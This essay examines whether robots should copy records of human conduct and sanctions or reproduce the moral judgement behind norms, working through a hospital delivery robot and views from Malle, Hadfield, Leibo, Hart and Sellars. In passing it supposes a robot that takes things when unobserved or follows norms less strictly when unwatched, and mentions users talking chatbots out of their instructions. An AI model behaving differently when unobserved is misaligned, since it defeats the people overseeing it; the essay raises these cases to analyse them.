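# Should robots replicate human moral judgement or only the record of human behaviour?

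## The question and the basic terms

Robots and software agents that work among people have to act within norms, which are rules about what one must, may or must not do. Designers can train a machine on records of how people behave, so that it does what people do, or they can try to give it whatever people use to judge whether an act is required or forbidden. Researchers in robotics, law and philosophy disagree about whether records of behaviour are enough. Part of the disagreement is about what a norm is and what it takes to follow one.

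Suppose a delivery robot carries meals, linen and medicines around a hospital. For a year its sensors have logged where the staff walk, who steps into the lift before whom, what they pick up at a bedside and how people nearby react. The robot has two rules to follow on its rounds. It must let people who reached the lift before it go in first, and it must not take medicine from the bedside of a patient who is too confused to object. Nothing physical enforces either rule. The lift doors open for the robot whoever came first, and its gripper can pick up a cup of tablets as easily as an empty glass.

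*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care-home robot with much the same problem. It has to use the behaviour and reactions of the people around it to learn unwritten local expectations, such as where to walk without disturbing residents and how residents line up for snacks.

The hospital robot's designers could have it copy what the logged staff would have done in a similar situation. Or they could have it reproduce the judgement that guided the staff, for instance that the woman with the walking frame was there first, or that these tablets are not for taking. On an ordinary day both approaches produce the same behaviour, because a porter who waits his turn would also say that he ought to. They produce different behaviour when the porter is late and pushes in, since a robot that faithfully copies his conduct would push in too. They may also differ when something happens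 that the log does not cover.

The question matters in practice mainly because robots will face new situations. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that capable AI agents will meet far more situations than anyone can write rules for. People who leave a robot alone with a patient have to trust what it will do in situations the rules don't cover. The question also matters for accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry summarises the view of Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood that norms serve to let people hold one another to account. It is unclear how people could do that with a machine that cannot report which rule it acted on.

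### Four kinds of record

"Learning from human behaviour" can mean learning from at least four kinds of data, which people often run together.

| Record | At the lift | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct: what people did | A porter with an empty trolley lets three visitors in ahead of him | A nurse leaves a full cup of tablets on a sleeping patient's tray |
| Sanctions: how others rewarded or punished it | Someone mutters when a doctor slips in first | A senior nurse snaps at a cleaner who cleared the cup away |
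| Verdicts: stated judgements that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required | In a staff survey, most respondents call pushing in wrong | An incident report classes the removal as unacceptable |
| Stated reasons: what people offer in support of a verdict | "They were here before us" | "She needs that dose, and she couldn't tell you to leave it" |

The behavioural record consists of conduct and sanctions. It is data on what people did, including how they reacted to what others did. A collection of verdicts is also a record, but it records judgements. One remark can belong in several rows. Someone who tells the doctor "You should have waited, they were first" is punishing him, judging him and giving a reason.

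The rows are still worth keeping apart because each can occur without the others. Sanctions in particular can give an offender very little information. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, counts as punishment any response that leaves someone worse off for their behaviour, including mockery, criticism and exclusion as well as injury and loss. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, add that many such responses are low-information signals, like silence or avoidance, from which the offender cannot tell which rule he broke. The doctor can tell from the muttering at the lift only that something displeased somebody. Stated reasons have a different weakness, since they may be afterthoughts. A nurse who left the cup because she was busy can still correctly explain why it should stay there.

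Large language models complicate matters because, although they usually get further training on examples, feedback and written principles, they first learn to continue text that contains traces of all four records. Novels describe conduct, threads in which neighbours shame a queue-jumper show sanctions, advice columns contain verdicts, and the minutes of ethics committees contain reasons. The quality of the reasons varies widely. Lazar remarks on how much obviously bad moral reasoning the training data contain, and treats it as an open question why models learn the good kind. Calling a language model an imitator therefore explains little unless one also specifies what it imitates.

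### Regularities, habits and norms

A regularity is any pattern in conduct, whatever its cause. For example, hospital staff walk upright because of their anatomy. A habit is a regularity that people keep up because they are used to it or like it. The night staff habitually take the north lift because it stops near the coffee machine, and nobody minds if a colleague takes the south lift.

A norm needs something more. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define it as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that enough individuals in the community

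1. in fact follow the instruction (prevalence), and
2. demand of each other that they follow it (normative demand).

In their own café examples, putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it but don't require it of each other. Queueing to order is a norm because people do expect it of each other. The lift rule is the same sort of norm.

Demand comes in degrees. English has a scale that runs from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and another from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". To capture this, Malle and colleagues write a norm as

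$$N_i := \mathbb{D}(A_k, C_j)$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ gives the action $A_k$ in the context $C_j$ a value between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for optional. Waiting one's turn at the lift might get 0.8 on a quiet afternoon. Taking a confused patient's medicine gets 0, or something very close to it. Prevalence can then enter as a confidence interval around the value. The two quantities usually move together, but neither reduces to the other: when norms change, people sometimes go on demanding what fewer and fewer of them do.

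Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of this definition. Violations often draw sanctions, but in their view a community could have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce. Li and colleagues, by contrast, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. In the simulated communities they use for testing, at least one resident agent breaks the norm in every learning episode, so that a newcomer has something to observe. The difference matters for a robot with a log because, if nobody on the ward has ever taken medicine from a confused patient, the log contains no sanction for doing so.

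The prevalence condition also has opponents. Brennan and his co-authors set out their view in *Explaining Norms*, which Galoob and Hill (2015) review in *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance*. On this view, a principle is a norm of a group when a significant proportion of the members hold attitudes that match it (they judge breaches wrong, say, or resent them) and a significant proportion know that this is so. The members need not follow the principle themselves. The book's example is a norm against urinating in public swimming pools, in a place where people routinely do it and disapprove of those who do. Suppose most of the hospital staff pushed into the lift when they were late, and still resented anyone else who did. Brennan and his co-authors would still count the rule as a norm, but it would no longer meet the first condition of the 2019 definition. From here on, "social norm" has the stricter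 sense of a rule that holds in a community because its members by and large follow it and demand it of one another.

A moral norm is a rule that people think is binding whether or not any community follows or demands it. Galoob and Hill report that Brennan and his co-authors draw a similar distinction, in which moral norms rest on judgements that are independent of social practices, and social norms rest at least partly on attitudes that depend on those practices. If the hospital switched to letting trolleys on first, the right thing to do at the lift would change too. But if staff on a ward gradually began taking confused patients' tablets for themselves, and everyone who worked there came to expect it, most people would say that the staff were doing wrong, not that the rule had changed.

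The medicine rule also meets both conditions of the 2019 definition, since hospital staff follow it and demand that their colleagues follow it. But they would not give those facts as the reason for the rule. *Norms: Inference and Interventions* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of moral psychology, mentions a debate over whether moral and social norms are different types. Psychologists have a test for telling them apart.

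### Conforming and following

Someone can do what a norm says without taking any notice of it. Malle and colleagues therefore distinguish the existence of a norm from an agent's representation of it and compliance with it. The norm exists if the community meets the two conditions. An agent has a norm representation if it knows that the community meets them. It complies with the norm only if that knowledge leads it to try to follow the instruction. If a timer held the hospital robot at the lift doors for ten seconds, people who were waiting would usually get in ahead of it, but on these definitions the robot would neither represent the norm nor comply with it.

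"Comply" has a looser sense in ordinary English, so "conform" and "follow" are clearer. An agent conforms to a norm when it does what the norm requires, for any reason or none, so the robot with the timer conforms. An agent follows a norm when it does what the norm requires because the norm requires it, or because of the reason behind the norm.

The words come from Brennan and his co-authors, who use "follow" more narrowly. For them, a person follows a norm only if she justifies her act by the fact that the norm requires it, and acting on other considerations associated with the norm counts as conforming. The wider sense suits moral norms better. A nurse might leave the tablets alone because the patient needs them, without ever thinking of a rule. She would seem merely to conform under the narrower usage. She does not even comply under the 2019 definition, because what her colleagues do and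 demand plays no part in her thinking. Both results look wrong, because she acted on exactly the right consideration.

Following a norm and conforming to it can look identical in a log of behaviour. But Galoob and Hill point out that behaviour alone cannot satisfy every norm. Fiduciary duties, such as a trustee's duty to act for someone else's benefit, govern how a person deliberates as well as what she does.

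### Inference from a norm and understood reference

Inference from a norm means working out what the norm requires in a new case, what it excludes, when it gives way and what justifies it. Suppose a visitor waiting for a lift steps aside to take a phone call just as the doors open. To decide whether she keeps her place, people will probably consider why the order matters. The case is easier if a resuscitation team runs up with a trolley, because the order obviously gives way. The bedside rule has different exceptions. If the pharmacy recalls a contaminated batch, the tablets should be removed, because the rule protects the patient and the tablets now endanger her. The rule mentions only medicine, but the reason for it also applies to her hearing aid, and it excludes coaxing a nod out of her to get round the rule.

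Understood reference means knowing what a norm's words refer to in the world. "Waiting" covers the man on the bench watching the floor numbers but not the cleaner mopping in front of the doors. "Object" is harder to apply, because a robot whose software registers only spoken refusals will not count a patient who turns her face away as objecting. To apply "too confused to object", the robot must also distinguish a patient who is silent because she agrees from one who is silent because she no longer follows what is going on. The submitted version of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* makes the general point that a robot that knows "if C, then A" must still identify when C holds and then produce the right kind of A.

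Either ability can fail while the other works. A robot could reason correctly about objections but have a classifier that mistakes delirium for consent. Another could detect delirium reliably but draw no conclusion about the hearing aid. This report uses both phrases as convenient labels with only these meanings, though philosophers use "inference" and "reference" in many other senses.

"Normative competence", the ability to act well under norms, is an established term, but its users disagree on what it involves. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines it as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. Li and colleagues use a version of this definition, as do Wynn and colleagues, who require the agent to learn from interaction alone which norms a community enforces, without relying on its training.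 This already takes more than copying, because an agent that copies its hosts' quirks along with their rules has not told the two apart. The hospital robot would be competent in this sense if it noticed the muttering, connected it with having rolled in ahead of the visitors, and hung back the next time.

Lazar uses the same term, normative competence, for the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He separates an analytical part, knowing which reasons support which actions, from a behavioural part, being disposed to act on them, and he thinks a person can have either without the other. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also describes a normative competence that goes beyond superficial compliance. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, prefer the term moral competence and list five elements of it: a system of norms, a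 moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. They write that competent moral action takes decision making and "not just imitating norm-conforming behavior". A robot that hangs back after the muttering, without understanding why anyone minded, is normatively competent by the sanction-based definition but not by Lazar's.

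## The case that regular conduct and sanctions are enough

Some researchers would be content with a robot that hangs back after the muttering and has no idea why anyone minded. The argument for their position has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Norms are public. Whether a community has a norm depends on what its members do and how they react to one another, and anyone can observe both.
2. People learn norms from that same conduct and those same reactions.
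3. If a system tracks conduct and reactions as well as a competent member of the community does, and acts accordingly, the community can ask nothing more of it.
4. Therefore the system needs no further inner understanding of norms.

No author defends the argument in exactly this form. It combines claims that different people make for different purposes, and some of them would not draw its conclusion.

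The first premise is most plausible for unwritten norms. A visitor from abroad who wonders whether a hospital has a rule about using the lift can watch who boards when, notice whom people mutter at, and ask. It is hard to see how a norm could guide people if none of them could tell what it required.

The second premise is a claim about psychology. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarise an account by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. On this account, people act in ways that win approval and avoid disapproval (compliance), react well or badly to what others do (enforcement), and use normative language to judge what is appropriate (commentary). Heyes holds that commentary builds on the other two, and that people learn through it to reason explicitly about what one must or may do.

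Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which is more demanding than it looks. A nurse knows what to do at the lift when a resuscitation team arrives, even if she has never seen it happen, so a robot that could only replay its log would fall short of a competent member. The robot has to predict what people would do, and how they would react, in cases the log doesn't contain. If it predicts correctly and acts on those predictions, the argument goes, its colleagues have nothing to complain about, since they don't check one another for inner understanding either. Conduct alone cannot satisfy fiduciary duties, so a defender has to call them an exception or say that people ultimately enforce them through conduct.

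### Sanctions and the institutions that classify conduct

The sanction-based definition of normative competence comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, which builds on a theory of social order that Hadfield developed with Barry Weingast. Hadfield and Weingast ask how to get ordinary people to punish, and to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on how to get people to comply. They reason that self-interested people will avoid whatever their neighbours reliably punish.

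To punish the same things, people need a shared classification of behaviour as punishable or not. Hadfield and Weingast call whatever supplies it a classification institution. Courts and legislatures are examples, but one can also be entirely implicit. An outsider then has to work out the classification by observing which behaviours people choose without being punished and which tempting ones they avoid or punish, or by asking members what they allow. This is close to the first premise of the argument.

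The theory requires only that agents pursue their own goals, so Hadfield and colleagues think it applies to machines too. They doubt that developers can build the norms in beforehand, because even the laws and customs that people use to fill gaps in their instructions have gaps. In one of their examples, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The agent's instructions about price, quality and reliability don't settle how it should respond, so it has to find out what the community accepts.

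Hadfield and colleagues want developers to build agents that can

- detect sanctions, including quiet ones such as customers drifting away, and attribute them to particular actions;
- forecast how people would classify an action that the agent has not yet tried;
- learn what sanctioning has in common across different communities;
- find the right authority and query it when a norm is unclear;
- tell the people they act for what a breach would cost, and separate a deliberate challenge to a norm from a malfunction.

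They also want agents to help impose sanctions, for example by refusing to trade with firms that flout the law. If machines replaced human trading partners and never did this, people would have less reason to obey the law.

The other half of their programme is a proposal for Model Specification Institutions, in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries, chosen democratically and not by AI developers, would write and update a document of standards. The institutions would also produce example cases for training and answer queries from agents at work. A hard query could go to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's answer and is regularly checked against real juries. In the supplier case, a general clause against yielding to political pressure might be enough for the agent to refuse the official. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the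 agent might need a ruling, because it would matter whether a court had found the accusation true.

Hadfield and colleagues also define competence formally. A classification scheme $C$ labels each action in each situation as permissible or impermissible. The agent does not know $C$, or who will punish what, so it holds beliefs about both and updates them on feedback. It is $\epsilon$-competent if, across a range of possible communities, its performance is within $\epsilon$ of that of an agent that knew everything from the start. They point out that $\epsilon$ cannot fall below some minimum if an agent can only learn a rule by breaking it and being punished. That minimum may be tolerable at the lift, where people would only mutter at a mistake. At the bedside, the robot would have to take somebody's tablets before it could learn that this is forbidden.

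A robot can be competent in this sense and still cheat. If it knew exactly when the night staff were out of sight, it could take things without being sanctioned. Hadfield and colleagues therefore add a second property, normative compliance. They measure it by how many more sanctionable actions an agent takes than it would under the community's equilibrium, whether or not anyone catches it. They connect this with Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer of one's own conduct. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would blame him.

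So Hadfield and her co-authors do not think that predicting and avoiding actual sanctions is enough. A defender of the argument can accommodate this by changing the third premise to require that the system track what the community would sanction if it saw everything. The standard is still the community's classification. A robot that does nothing the hospital classes as punishable is perfectly compliant, even if the hospital's classification is a bad one. Smith's phrase "the natural and proper object of blame" seems to mean more than conduct that a community classes as punishable.

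### Appropriateness as pattern completion

The agents in this programme avoid sanctions because sanctions leave them worse off. Joel Leibo and a group based mostly at Google DeepMind have a theory in which such losses play no basic part. They first presented it in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) and gave more formal definitions in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026).

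In the 2024 version, Leibo and colleagues revisit a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone, because the phone probably belongs to someone. The problem looked hard when people assumed that a designer would have to write common sense into a numerical reward. Leibo and colleagues reply that a language model already contains this knowledge, so a designer can tell the robot to act as a human janitor would. They think the system is more likely to fail by losing track of its role, as when a user talks a chatbot out of its instructions, than by ignoring side effects.

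To explain decisions, the theory models an adult as an actor with something like a language model in the head, already trained on the surrounding culture. The actor receives an observation, retrieves relevant memories and asks itself a series of questions. Each answer becomes part of the context for the next, and the last answer is the action. For appropriate behaviour, the questions are what kind of situation this is, what kind of person I am, and what a person such as I does in a situation such as this. The hospital robot would answer "lift opening, three people waiting", then "service robot with linen, no emergency", then "waits". It would not have to calculate how much it gains by waiting. On this theory, listing options and choosing the one with the highest expected value is another learned series of questions, which people use where doing so is appropriate.

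A **convention** is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. The 2026 version tests for sensitivity to convention by replacing a fraction $f$ of the actor's memories of people doing $a$ in some context with memories of people doing $a'$. The actor is sensitive to convention if it becomes more likely to do $a'$ as $f$ grows. If someone edited the hospital log so that trolleys boarded first in half the entries, a convention-sensitive robot would board first more often.

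To count precedents, the actor has to know which episodes are instances of the same thing. No two entries in the log are identical. Leibo and colleagues handle this with a definition of similar meaning. An expression $u$ is $\epsilon$-similar to $v$ in a context $c$ when

$$D_{KL}\left[\,p(\cdot \mid c)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid r^{u\to v}(c))\,\right] < \epsilon$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid c)$ is the network's forecast of what comes next in context $c$, and $r^{u\to v}(c)$ is the same context with $u$ substituted for $v$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the forecast after the substitution departs from the original forecast, and is zero when they are the same. By this measure, two expressions mean nearly the same if swapping them hardly changes the forecast.

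The lift example can be worked through with invented numbers. After "the porter waited for the visitors", the network gives a 95% chance that everyone boards quietly and a 5% chance that someone mutters. After "the porter let the visitors go first", it gives 94% and 6%. The divergence between the two forecasts is about 0.001, so with $\epsilon$ at 0.01 the network treats them as the same act. After "the porter stepped in ahead of the visitors", it gives 40% and 60%. The divergence from the first forecast is about 0.7, so the network treats this as a different act.

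Similarity in this sense depends on the network. If a robot's network predicted the same events after "she said nothing because she agreed" and "she said nothing because she could no longer follow", the two sentences would have the same meaning for the robot. Its precedents for taking things from consenting patients would then also count as precedents for taking them from confused ones. A better network would distinguish the two, but under this definition networks can be judged only by their forecasts.

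**Sanctions** are utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. Formally, a sanction is socially caused information that reverses which of two actions the actor is more likely to take. The robot was more likely to roll in than to wait before the muttering, and more likely to wait after it. The person a sanction is about need not be present. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark and so isn't punished by it.

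Behaviour is normative when a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Generically" means that the convention holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. If four night nurses have a running joke that whoever brings the coffee boards first, their convention is too narrow to make a norm. The convention concerns how people react to the behaviour, so the behaviour itself may be fairly rare, as Brennan and his co-authors also allow.

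Leibo and colleagues offer some evidence that competent people manage without being able to explain the norms they follow. They distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on what breaches an implicit norm but can't state the rule. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla in which people made moral judgements while doing another mental task. Their judgements stayed the same, but their rationalisations disappeared, which suggests that the reasons did not produce the judgements. If so, it would be odd to demand more of a robot than of the staff it works with. But people can understand something they can't explain on the spot, and a nurse who could give no reason while busy with another task might give a good one a minute later.

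In the 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues also answer those who insist on reasons. They treat standards of argument and evidence as norms too, which communities maintain by sanctioning bad reasoning. A robot that justified its conduct in terms the hospital accepted would then be completing another culturally learned pattern, and reason would not be a separate faculty that the robot could lack. The drawback is that what counts as a good reason then also depends on what some community rewards. They accept this, and add that some communities, above all scientific ones, have come to let feedback from the physical world settle what is correct.

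They present the theory as a simpler alternative to accounts based on rational choice, and claim that it explains the same facts without assigning payoffs in advance. They conjecture, but don't show, that populations of such actors would keep their norms and that newcomers would adopt them. Pattern completion also doesn't remove the problem of the unobserved robot. If people follow norms less strictly when nobody is watching, an accurate predictor of people will predict that, and a robot that acts on those predictions will do the same.

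### Norms in animals

If animals have norms, then a community can have norms even when none of its members can state a rule. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) defines "normative regularities" as "socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community". Conformity here means only that similar behaviour is common. Social maintenance means that others encourage conformity or discourage deviation, through punishment but also through acceptance and status. The definition doesn't include beliefs about what one ought to do.

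Andrews and colleagues leave such beliefs out for a methodological reason. Researchers have proposed many mechanisms behind human norms, including explicit rules, social emotions, beliefs about other people's beliefs, and plain reinforcement learning. Several probably operate in people, and researchers don't agree on which are essential. Defining norms by one mechanism would assume an answer to what produces them before anyone has investigated it. Andrews and colleagues would rather identify the regularities first and then find out what causes them. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, 2024) suggests methods for doing this with wild and captive primates.

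Second, psychological definitions tend to require too much. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they believe that most others conform to it and that most others think they should conform too. Andrews and colleagues note that most developmental psychologists think children can't attribute beliefs to others until about age four and a half. Yet children of two or three react badly to people who break norms, according to studies that Leibo and colleagues cite. Either these children are enforcing something other than norms, or norms don't depend on attributing beliefs.

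One objection is that the definition is too broad. Mormon crickets march in swarms, and those that fall out of line get eaten by their neighbours. This meets the definition, because marching in line is a common pattern that the neighbours maintain. Andrews and colleagues accept that the crickets qualify and say that the definition is deliberately broad, because a stricter one can come later if evidence supports it. They distinguish the crickets from human queues with a five-level scale of rule-following. The lowest level, which includes the crickets, covers patterns that arise from shared biology with very little mental representation. The second covers patterns learned through simple reinforcement, and the highest covers rules that people state and discuss in public language. A hospital robot that learned to wait only because muttering lowered its reward would be at the second level.

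Andrews and colleagues call the evidence for norms in animals other than humans "only suggestive". In one experiment, groups of vervet monkeys learned to prefer either blue or pink maize, and monkeys that moved between groups switched to the local colour although both were available. Researchers generally don't know what happens to an animal that refuses to switch. If nothing happens, the preference is a shared habit. For the vervet case to be evidence of a norm, Heyes says in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, newcomers would have to adopt the local preference because residents rewarded it or punished the alternative. The residents would not have to think of their preference as typical of the group, or intend to correct anybody. In her view, compliance and enforcement are each necessary for implicit normativity, and together they are sufficient.

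This definition supports only part of the case for robots. If it is right, a norm can exist in a community whose members have no thoughts about norms. But it doesn't follow that a newcomer who fits in is following the norm rather than merely conforming to it. The definition also concerns social norms, and philosophers who discuss morality in animals usually require more for morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) describes a general assumption in that debate that behaviour alone is not enough, and that a mindless automaton could not count as a moral creature.

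### Two proposals for robots

Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018), in *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI*, apply a similar idea to robotics. Much of the debate about robot ethics concerns dilemmas on which people disagree, and they take this as a sign that researchers are asking the wrong questions. They suggest aiming for behaviour that seems socially acceptable rather than ethically ideal. A robot would learn this behaviour during development, partly through social rewards, though they think plain reinforcement learning is too limited to teach it. This seems a reasonable target for the lift, but at the bedside the robot would act rightly only as long as the people around it find the right things acceptable.

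Brinck, Balkenius and Johansson (2016), in *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction*, are more concerned with timing. They argue that social robots should behave similarly to humans, which depends on whether designers can make robots coordinate their behaviour with people's expectations. In their view, norms regulate an interaction while it is going on. For example, when two people reach a lift together, a glance and a half-step back may settle who goes first, while a table of arrival times would not help them decide.

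The proposal fits the first two premises well, since glances and half-steps are observable conduct. But Brinck and colleagues also write that agents rely on information about their own and others' attention, intention and emotion. A camera can record that a man has stepped back, but the robot has to infer that he is giving way rather than going back for a coat he left in the ward. So even a proposal centred on fluent interaction requires the robot to have some understanding of what people are trying to do.

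### Recognising a sanction

The same difficulty affects sanctions. Everything so far assumes that a robot can tell when somebody is sanctioning it and what for. If the woman with the walking frame mutters near the lift, she may be annoyed with the robot, or the lift may be slow, or her hip may hurt. If it is the robot, she may be annoyed because it boarded first, because it was beeping or because its trolley blocked the doors. And if it was the boarding, the rule might protect whoever came first, or visitors, or people who have trouble standing. Andrews and colleagues mention the general problem that any observed behaviour is consistent with infinitely many rules.

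None of the definitions removes this difficulty. Hadfield and colleagues separate third-party punishment, which enforces a shared classification, from retaliation by someone acting only on a private sense of having been wronged, but the two can look exactly alike. Leibo and colleagues' formal condition on sanctions is too broad on its own. A cleaner's warning that the lift's doors are jamming is socially caused information that may well make the robot wait when it would have boarded, yet the cleaner has not disapproved of anything. Their informal definition, on which a sanction conveys approval or disapproval, excludes this case, but recognising disapproval is the skill in question. They themselves say that convention determines which behaviours count as sanctions and whether they are positive or negative. A learner would then need to know some conventions before it could learn any norms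 from sanctions.

Heyes's position suggests that learners don't have to interpret sanctions. If enforcers need not intend to correct anyone, a sanction has no hidden message to misread, and the learner need only respond to whatever follows its behaviour. That may be right for vervets, but it doesn't help a robot that hears muttering when it pushes in, concludes that it should stop beeping, and keeps pushing in.

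A better reply is that the robot can interpret a muttering by comparing many trips. Over a few hundred of them, it will sometimes wait and beep and sometimes board first in silence, and complaints will follow only one of these. It can also look for what sanctions have in common across wards, or ask people. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some cues, such as ostracism, may be near-universal, while others, such as rude gestures, work only where people collectively recognise them. A learner could start with the first kind and use them to learn the second. The actors in their account also begin with a culture already learned from text. On this reply, recognising sanctions does take understanding, but that understanding consists in predicting people well, which a system can learn to do from the record. This is compatible with the argument's conclusion, which denied only that anything further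 was necessary.

The reply works well for the lift, where breaches are frequent and do little harm. It is much weaker for the bedside, where the log may contain no breaches and there is no acceptable way to try one. The robot would have to rely on what it learned from text, and the most useful text would be people's verdicts that taking a confused patient's medicine is wrong and their stated reasons. Leibo and colleagues could reply that these are sanctions too, since they define sanctions to include utterances that convey disapproval. But if sanctions include everything people write about what is wrong and why, "conduct and sanctions" covers much more than frowns and muttering. To learn from a sentence about confused patients, the robot must also be able to tell which patients on its round are confused.

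## The case that following a norm takes inference and understood references

A robot that predicted muttering accurately could work among the hospital staff without much trouble. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar concession about people in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined an observer who records what the members of a group regularly do and how they react to anyone who does otherwise. In time the observer can predict these reactions fairly well and so avoid unpleasant ones. But Hart thought that an observer who relied only on these records and predictions could not describe the group as having rules.

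Hart's example is a traffic light. Someone who watches a busy street for a while learns that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. To him the red light is a sign of what people will do, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a signal for them to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. If one of them drives through it, the others think they have a reason to be angry. Hart calls the drivers' attitude the internal point of view, and the observer's an extreme form of the external point of view.

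Hart argued against the theory that "you have an obligation" means "you will probably suffer if you don't". People can say that a man had an obligation to report for military service but had bribed the police and was in no danger, which would be a contradiction if the theory were right. A defender of the sanctions view can answer the bribery example by having the robot track what people would punish if they knew everything. Hart's main objection, that people who punish a breach think the breach justifies the punishment, is harder to answer. A robot that leaves the tablets alone because the staff would be angry has this backwards, since the staff would be angry because they think taking the tablets is wrong.

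Hart also thought that in a community without courts or police, people who follow the rules only to avoid penalties must be a minority. Otherwise they would face too little social pressure to fear. If robots replaced most of the porters, and each robot followed the rule only to avoid others' muttering, hardly anyone would be left to mutter. Hadfield and colleagues propose that machines help impose sanctions, which would restore some of the pressure. But machines that punished only to avoid punishment would still depend on someone else to care about the rule first.

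The internal point of view sounds like something private, such as a feeling of being bound. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), argues that it is an attitude of accepting a rule, and that it amounts to a commitment to do four things: conform to the rule, criticise people who break it, refrain from criticising the critics, and use words such as "ought" and "wrong" in the process. Any motive will do. Judges can accept the law simply to collect their pay. Shapiro also sorts out the attitudes that Hart's two labels cover, and the hospital robot could in principle take any of them:

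- As a behaviourist, it would record that muttering tends to follow when someone boards early.
- As a hermeneutic observer, who describes a practice through the attitudes of the people in it, it would report that the staff accept a rule about taking turns.
- As a "bad man", a figure from the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes who obeys the law only to escape its penalties, it would wait so that nobody muttered.
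- As a participant who accepts the rule, it would wait, tell a doctor who pushed in that he should have waited, and treat the same criticism of itself as fair.

All four of Shapiro's commitments are dispositions to act or speak, so nothing in his account obviously excludes a machine. Anyone who uses Hart against the sanctions view has to explain what a robot would still lack if engineers trained all four into it. The most plausible answer is that the robot should criticise the doctor because he broke the rule, not because criticism usually comes next. Acceptance in Hart's sense is also too weak for the medicine rule, because a nurse who thought the rule pointless but followed and enforced it for the sake of her salary would count as accepting it.

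### Conforming to a rule, learning its pattern and obeying it

Hart's participants already have a language in which to criticise one another. Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), asked how anyone could learn one. Suppose learning a language means learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule, a child must understand it, so she must already know a language in which someone can state it to her. She would need a second language to learn her first, a third to learn her second, and so on without end.

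Saying that speakers only conform to the rules stops the regress, but conforming is too easy to count as following them. Sellars notes that a person can conform to the rule "do A in C" without the idea ever occurring to him, and without words for A or C. The robot with a ten-second timer conforms to the lift rule in this way.

Sellars described a kind of behaviour between conforming to a rule by accident and obeying it. His example was the dance by which bees direct one another to food. A bee makes each turn because of that turn's place in the whole dance, though no bee has the dance in mind. Waggish's blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes his 1974 definition, under which behaviour is pattern-governed if it shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it, and not because whoever behaves that way intends it. A robot that learned to wait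 from people's reactions would fit this description. Its waiting wouldn't be an accident, because the people who reacted had the rule in mind even if the robot did not. By contrast, a nurse who thinks "they were here first, so I'll wait" obeys the rule.

The regress is also a problem for the most demanding critics of imitation. If following a norm always required a prior thought about the norm, nobody could start, so some of the competence has to come from training. Sellars held that people also learn through training to move from one sentence to another. A child learns the pattern of going from "she's asleep" to "she can't say yes" before she can state the rule behind it. A machine might learn such moves too, but Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what they are. Without an explanation, it is hard to say whether a language model's step from one sentence to the next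 is such a move.

### What understanding a social norm might require

Brandl and Esken (2017), in *The problem of understanding social norms*, argue that nobody has good evidence that robots understand norms. Their argument has four steps:

1. On the view they oppose, a basic sensitivity to norms requires no mindreading (attributing beliefs, intentions and other mental states), so other animals may have it.
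2. This view is mistaken, for reasons that they take from John Searle's theory of institutional facts and Michael Tomasello's theory of collective intentionality.
3. The same reasons apply to robots, whose social behaviour doesn't reach the level at which an understanding of norms becomes crucial.
4. So there is no evidence in sight that robots are social agents in the strong sense that requires such an understanding.

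For Searle, an institutional fact exists only because people collectively accept that one thing counts as another in some context, as when a piece of printed paper counts as ten pounds. Being next for the lift is a fact of this kind. The man on the bench is next because people accept that arriving first gives him a place in the queue, which entitles him to enter before everyone behind him, even if he is sitting furthest from the doors. A creature that responded only to bodies and noises would notice where he was sitting but not that he was next.

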